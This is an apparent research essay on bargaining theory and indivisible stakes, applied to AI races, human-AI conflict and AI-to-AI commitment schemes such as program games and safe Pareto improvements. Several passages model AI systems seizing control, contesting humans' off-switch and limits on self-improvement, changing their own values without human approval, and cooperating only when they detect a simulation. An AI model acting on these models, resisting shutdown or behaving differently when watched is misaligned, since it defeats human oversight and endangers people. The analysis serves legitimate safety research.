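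If two equal states stayed roughly level, neither would have to rely on a winner's goodwill. Suppose a decisive lead is worth 1 to either state, being dominated is worth 0, and a race has a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster for both, also worth 0. Each then expects 0.4 from racing. If staying level is worth 0.45 to each, both prefer it, even though the lead can't be divided. But a state that raced in secret might have a 70 percent chance of finishing first if disaster is avoided, which would raise its expected value to 0.56. If getting caught leads to an open race worth 0.4, cheating is worse than staying level only when inspectors have at least a 69 percent chance of catching it in time.

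In the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage suggests starting inspections with chips, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Countries that pass inspections could get better chips and early access to the commercial benefits of AI, and those that cheat could lose them. But an inspector who knows where the chips are may not know what they are computing, and a country with better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware.

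### Dividing resources between humans and AI systems

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours and about as much power as humanity. The two sides dispute resources that they can divide in any proportion. Goldstein examines information failures, power shifts and missing focal points as the main causes of war, and does not examine indivisibility as a cause.

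An information failure is likely because nobody has fought such a war, and scores on AI tests do not translate into odds of victory. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be docile. Suppose a fight would destroy a fifth of the pot, humans are certain of winning, and the AI systems put their own chance at 40 percent. Humans would then expect fighting to get them 80 percent of the original pot, and the AI systems would expect 32 percent, so no split could satisfy both sides.

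Power may shift quickly toward AI systems as developers use more data and computing power, or as the systems start to improve themselves. If the systems' chance of winning rose from 10 percent now to 50 percent later, humanity's chance would drop by 40 percentage points. With the same losses from fighting, a 25-point drop is enough for a patient side in Powell's model to attack. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) includes the same commitment problem in its model of humans and AI.

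Focal points are obvious limits that enemies can respect without an agreement, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own, so we may have nothing to spare in return for their sparing ours. In Goldstein's example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. If only one side escalates, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. Each side will therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to hold back too. The lack of focal points helps explain how a war would escalate more than why it would start.

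Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that humans and AI systems would have a visible border to respect. Using Antarctica would mean reopening the territorial claims that the Antarctic Treaty froze.

Distrust can cause a fight even when the two sides have no dispute over how to divide the stakes. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which humans either trust an AGI or try to shut it down, and the AGI either stays peaceful or tries to seize control. Peace can hold when both sides expect it, but both attack if each expects the other to. Under some incentives, conflict is the only outcome.

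### When the AI wants all of it

Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, covers indivisibility. Its companion page, AI Safety Book's *Conflict*, lists it as a third reason, after power shifts and information problems, why AI agents might fight each other or humans. The page defines it as a case where the parties "cannot split up between them the value that they are competing over". This definition can apply even to resources that are easy to divide, if one side has no use for just a part of them.

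Goldstein's two hardest disputes are whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether humans may keep an off-switch. Both can be divided, since the parties could limit improvement or fit the switch to only some systems. The difficulty is making such compromises last. Goldstein doubts they would hold because each one changes the balance of power and so affects the next negotiation.

A guarantor that could hold both sides to any agreement permanently would solve that problem. Humans and AI systems could then divide computing power, energy and land, and even allow some self-improvement. For most of the stakes in this literature, then, the argument depends mainly on distrust of a future stronger party, and indivisibility adds little.

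A settlement could still be bad for humans. If AI systems had a 98 percent chance of winning and their losses from fighting equaled 1 percent of the pot, they would accept no settlement that left humanity more than 3 percent. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* examines the hope that AI will keep needing what people supply, which would give people more bargaining power than their military strength alone.

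The stake would be indivisible if an AI system had a goal that it could achieve only by controlling everything, because partial control would be of no use to it. It would also be indivisible if people refused to give up final authority over their future, whatever they were offered in return. As in a land dispute, either party alone could make the stake indivisible. Goldstein's proposal to cap the growth of AI capabilities would make a sudden shift in power less likely, but it would not give the two sides a division they could both accept.

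## When AI systems bargain over indivisible stakes

Two states that toss a coin for a province need someone to hold the loser to the result, but two AI systems might be able to bind themselves. Each could show the other the code that governs its behaviour and change that code to make itself unable to break the deal. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives examples of what such systems might bargain over, including computing power, legal settlements and the instructions for a successor that they train together. Most of these are divisible, but a dispute over which system has final control of the successor would be all-or-nothing.

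### Indivisibility as a separate cause of conflict

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), asks why highly capable systems would fight when all of them would prefer some other outcome. The answer is a list of six causes:

- private information that the parties cannot or will not disclose
- inability to commit to a cooperative outcome
- indivisibility combined with inability to randomise
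- settling into a wasteful equilibrium when a better one is available
- miscoordination, where each side acts on a wrong guess about the other
- fear that the other side will punish cooperation

Clifton thinks the wasteful equilibrium and the fear of punishment are unlikely. Powell would count indivisibility as a commitment problem, but Clifton lists it separately because of a theorem about conditional commitments.

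*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates its theorem with a game in which two players can each fight for a prize or give it up. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give up, neither gets anything. Each player gets more by fighting, whatever the other does, so without commitments both fight.

Now suppose each player submits a lottery it would accept, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both name the same lottery, they add their numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.83 and 0.41 give 0.24. In a fair lottery, player 1 wins if the result is below 0.5. If they name different lotteries, both fall back on fighting, so a player who names a different lottery gets 2 instead of an expected 5. Neither player can gain by choosing a particular number, because the result is random as long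 as the other player's number is random.

The theorem says that this works for any two-player game with a finite number of actions and complete information. The players can reach any outcome, including a lottery, that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee itself alone. How much they gain in the example depends on what they are able to do:

| What the players can do | Best equal payoff |
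|---|---|
| Share a random draw, but not bind themselves | 2 |
| Bind themselves, but not randomise | 2 |
| Bind themselves and randomise separately | 3.125 |
| Bind themselves and share a random draw | 5 |

If the two systems randomise separately, the best they can do is for each to fight with probability 5/8. Both then fight 39 percent of the time, and 14 percent of the time both give up and nobody gets the prize.

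The table supports Clifton's decision to list the two causes separately, since the players need both a commitment and a shared draw to get the full benefit. In practice, though, two programs that can make conditional commitments will rarely lack a way to draw lots, because each can supply a number. Clifton lists the example of a lottery for a holy site under inability to commit.

The theorem also leaves the players many possible lotteries to choose from. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that reaching any one of them takes a lot of coordination.

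### A lottery for a holy site, step by step

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, command the forces on either side of a dispute over a holy site. They are equally strong and a war would destroy a fifth of the site's value, so each expects 0.4 from a war and 0.5 from a fair draw. They could proceed as follows:

1. Each writes a program that joins the draw if the other's program will join too, and fights otherwise.
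2. Each inspects the other's program.
3. Each hands its forces to a successor system whose goal is to carry out the result.
4. They make a random draw that neither can control.
5. The loser's successor gives up the site.

The first step looks circular, because A's decision depends on B's and B's depends on A's. The simplest solution is for each program to join only if the other program's text is identical to its own, but then a difference of one character would lead to war. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) builds on a more flexible method by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld. Each program joins outright with a small probability, such as 1 percent. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its decision. Two such programs simulate each other through about 100 levels on average, until one level joins outright and every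 level above it copies that choice. Against a program that always fights, a program using this method would fight 99 percent of the time.

For the draw, Kalai and colleagues suggest an electronic version of sealed envelopes. Each side announces a large number that is the product of two or three primes. The other side cannot tell which, as long as factoring such numbers is impractical. Both then reveal their factors, and A wins if they used the same number of primes. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) points out that with a cryptographic draw or a public source of randomness, anyone can check afterwards whether the parties did what the draw required. This would help if a court or concern for reputation holds them to the deal.

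A coin toss between states fails when the loser would rather fight than accept the result. AI systems could avoid this problem by handing control to successors whose only goal is to carry out the treaty, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". Both systems must hand over control and lose the power to fight before the draw. If one disarmed first, the other could attack, so they might need to transfer their forces in small matching steps.

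If A and B differ in strength, they also need to agree on the odds. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country that could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. An AI system could instead disclose its strength only to a program that has bound itself not to exploit what it learns. The two systems might place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the commitments allow. If a copy tried to send anything else, the box would delete its contents.

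DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with this kind of disclosure, efficient outcomes are always possible in equilibrium. The result covers the kind of sale that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied, because parties that can verify each other's values do not need a subsidy to report honestly.

### Why the systems might still fight

Reading a program is of little use if a different program controls the rival's army. DiGiovanni and Clifton name this obstacle, and wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough for their scheme. A rival could also keep a second copy of itself on hardware that nobody has inspected. A program that can tell it is in a simulation could cooperate there and fight in reality, so DiGiovanni and Clifton's design hides from each program how many levels of simulation it is running inside.

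A neural network's commitments may also be implicit in millions of numerical settings, which would make them hard for another system to interpret. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that systems from different developers could understand each other's commitments unless the developers had coordinated beforehand.

Early systems may also be able to start a war before they can design a trustworthy successor. Clifton notes that even if they can design one, the work could put them at a disadvantage. Suppose A pauses its war preparations to build a successor that B can inspect, and its chance of winning falls from 50 to 35 percent in the meantime. If B attacked during the pause, A would expect 0.28, compared with 0.4 from fighting at once. The draw is worth 0.5 to A, so A should pause only if it thinks B is less than about 45 percent likely to attack.

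Besides disagreeing about who would win a war, as earlier sections discussed, the two sides may disagree about who would back down if they reached no deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, discuss this problem in the game of Chicken. Suppose a player gets 5 by standing firm while the other backs down, and the one who backs down gets 1. If both stand firm, each gets −9. Tossing a coin to decide who backs down is worth 3 to each on average, but if each expects the other to back down, both will refuse the coin toss, stand firm and get −9.

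Better ways to make binding commitments can worsen this. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, gives the example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either can see what the other has done.

The same thing can happen with an indivisible prize if the systems make demands about the odds. Suppose A and B can each bind a successor to refuse any draw that gives it less than a 55 percent chance of getting the holy site. As with governments that vow never to divide a territory, one such commitment leaves a deal possible, but two cause a war. A gains 0.05 by committing if B stays flexible, but loses 0.05 if B has committed too, because A then gets a war worth 0.4 instead of a 45 percent chance of the site. A therefore does better by committing whenever it thinks B is less than 50 percent likely to do so, and B can reason the same way.

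A could add a clause that withdraws its demand if B has made an incompatible one. But B could then exploit the clause by making a high demand, so A may prefer to leave it out. DiGiovanni adds that a system might avoid learning about its rival's commitments, so that the rival gains nothing by committing first. If both systems do this, they risk committing to incompatible demands.

A system could behave this way without having committed to anything. Clifton describes an unforgiving agent that would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Training could also produce spite, for instance if developers select systems for how well they do relative to their opponents. A spiteful system counts the other side's losses as a partial gain, which offsets some of its own losses from fighting and shrinks the bargaining range.

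### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that guarantees this result no matter which strategies they would have used without the change. The parties can therefore adopt it without agreeing on who would have won or backed down.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries that both want a desert with oil beneath it. Each appoints a commission, which can demand the desert or leave it to the other country. By default, an army backs each demand, and two demands lead to war. The countries could instead agree to send only their unarmed leaders, and instruct the commissions to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war.

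| Which commissions demand the desert | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs with unarmed leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choices and incentives as before, so they should make the same decisions. The only difference is that each country now gets 1 instead of −3 when both commissions demand the desert. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If both commissions were certain that the other would back down, both would demand the desert, and the change would leave each country better off by 4.

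Without the instruction to fear a harmless clash, both commissions would always demand the desert, since they would have nothing to lose. A country that would have got the whole desert under the old rules would then get 1 instead of 2. Each country's promise must also depend on the other's, because if only one country has an army, it gains 5 and the other loses 5.

It may be hard to prove that a negotiator fears a harmless outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a scheme that avoids this problem in the game of Chicken above, where every outcome except a clash gives the players a combined 6. The players agree that if both stand firm, they will settle peacefully and pay 24 to an outsider, which leaves each with −9, the same as a clash. Before they play, they sell the right to that payment. In the mixed equilibrium each stands firm one time in six, so both do so one time in 36 and the right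 is worth about 0.67. The players share this money whatever happens, and they have the same reasons as before to avoid both standing firm. The scheme works only if someone can collect a payment that hurts the players as much as a war would.

### A draw that replaces only the fight

The same idea can apply to the holy site. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies "renegotiation" programs, which bargain as they otherwise would but propose a better outcome if the bargaining is about to end in conflict. If A and B both demand the site, for example, each program could propose a random draw with the same odds of winning as the war. Each side's expected payoff would then be 0.5 instead of 0.4. If B would have backed down anyway, A still gets the site without a draw.

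Unlike an ordinary agreement to draw lots, this version lets each side keep hoping that the other will concede, but their proposals must still match. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that both sides know the odds of winning. They note that the two would still fight if one side insisted on drawing lots with those odds and the other insisted on an even chance.

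DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side prefers a program that secures it at least the payoff from its least favourite efficient outcome, provided neither side expects the other to bargain harder in response. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The guarantee does not require the parties to agree on one particular improvement.

This guarantee is weak for an all-or-nothing prize. A's least favourite efficient outcome is that B gets everything, which is worth 0 to A, less than the 0.4 A expects from a war. The guarantee would matter more in a nuclear crisis, where both sides could end up much worse off than if they had conceded.

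### The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that people or early systems could rule them out by mistake. One such improvement is for a system to deflect threats by adopting a surrogate goal, a new goal that it cares about slightly more than its original one, so that opponents threaten something harmless instead. If developers had forbidden the system to change its values without human approval, and a war had killed the people who could give it, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests that developers write in an exception for such cases.

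Under the group's 2026 agenda, researchers will test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, starting with chats and moving on to negotiations between AI agents. They will also study when each party would choose to take part, and write a case for AI companies to keep the option open. Finally, they will prepare for AI systems to do some of this research. The agenda does not report any results, though the group's informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

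One open question is whether making conflict less harmful would encourage parties to demand more, as insurance can encourage people to take risks. The agenda considers requiring each system to make the same demands it would make if its opponent had refused to take part. But a system could meet this condition and still have raised its demands earlier because it expected the opponent to take part. For example, it might demand 60 percent from everyone, when it would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known the opponent would refuse.

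The existing proofs also assume that the parties commit independently and that each can verify exactly how the other would have acted in other circumstances. The agenda points out that one of the published algorithms offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder.

### What experiments have tested

The results on conditional commitments and safe Pareto improvements are theorems about idealised players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often their methods apply by generating 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements available much more often. They calculated this from the games, without having any AI system decide whether to accept an improvement.

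Some experiments have AI systems bargain over whole items. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 study by Lewis and colleagues, in which software negotiated with people over small sets of books, hats and balls. An agent trained by trial and error to get a high score reached a deal less often than one trained to imitate people.

*MASTraceBench* (2026) gives language models a similar task. Two models take turns proposing how to allocate a pool of items, and each is given only its own values. If they run out of rounds, both get 0. A sample pool with three items of one kind and two of another has 12 possible allocations.

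This setup cannot show whether indivisibility causes conflict, because both sides get nothing if talks fail. Even with a single item, the model that gave it up would do no worse than if there were no agreement. Any failure to agree must therefore have another cause, such as private information or overly aggressive demands.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) has two models divide 10 hats, 10 books and 10 balls, which they can allocate in 1,331 ways. The models see each other's values and simultaneously request a whole number of each item. If they request more than 10 of an item in total, the rules divide the 10 in proportion to their requests. A model that asks for all 10 hats while the other asks for 5 gets 6.67 hats, so the items are divisible and incompatible demands do not destroy anything.

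A direct test could use the $100 object from earlier sections, with a fight worth $30 to each model. Researchers could randomly assign pairs of models to bargain with no draw, a draw the loser can ignore, or a binding draw. If Powell's argument is right, only the binding draw will prevent fights. If the models turned down a binding draw worth $50 to each and fought for $30 instead, they might share people's reluctance to leave a decision to chance.
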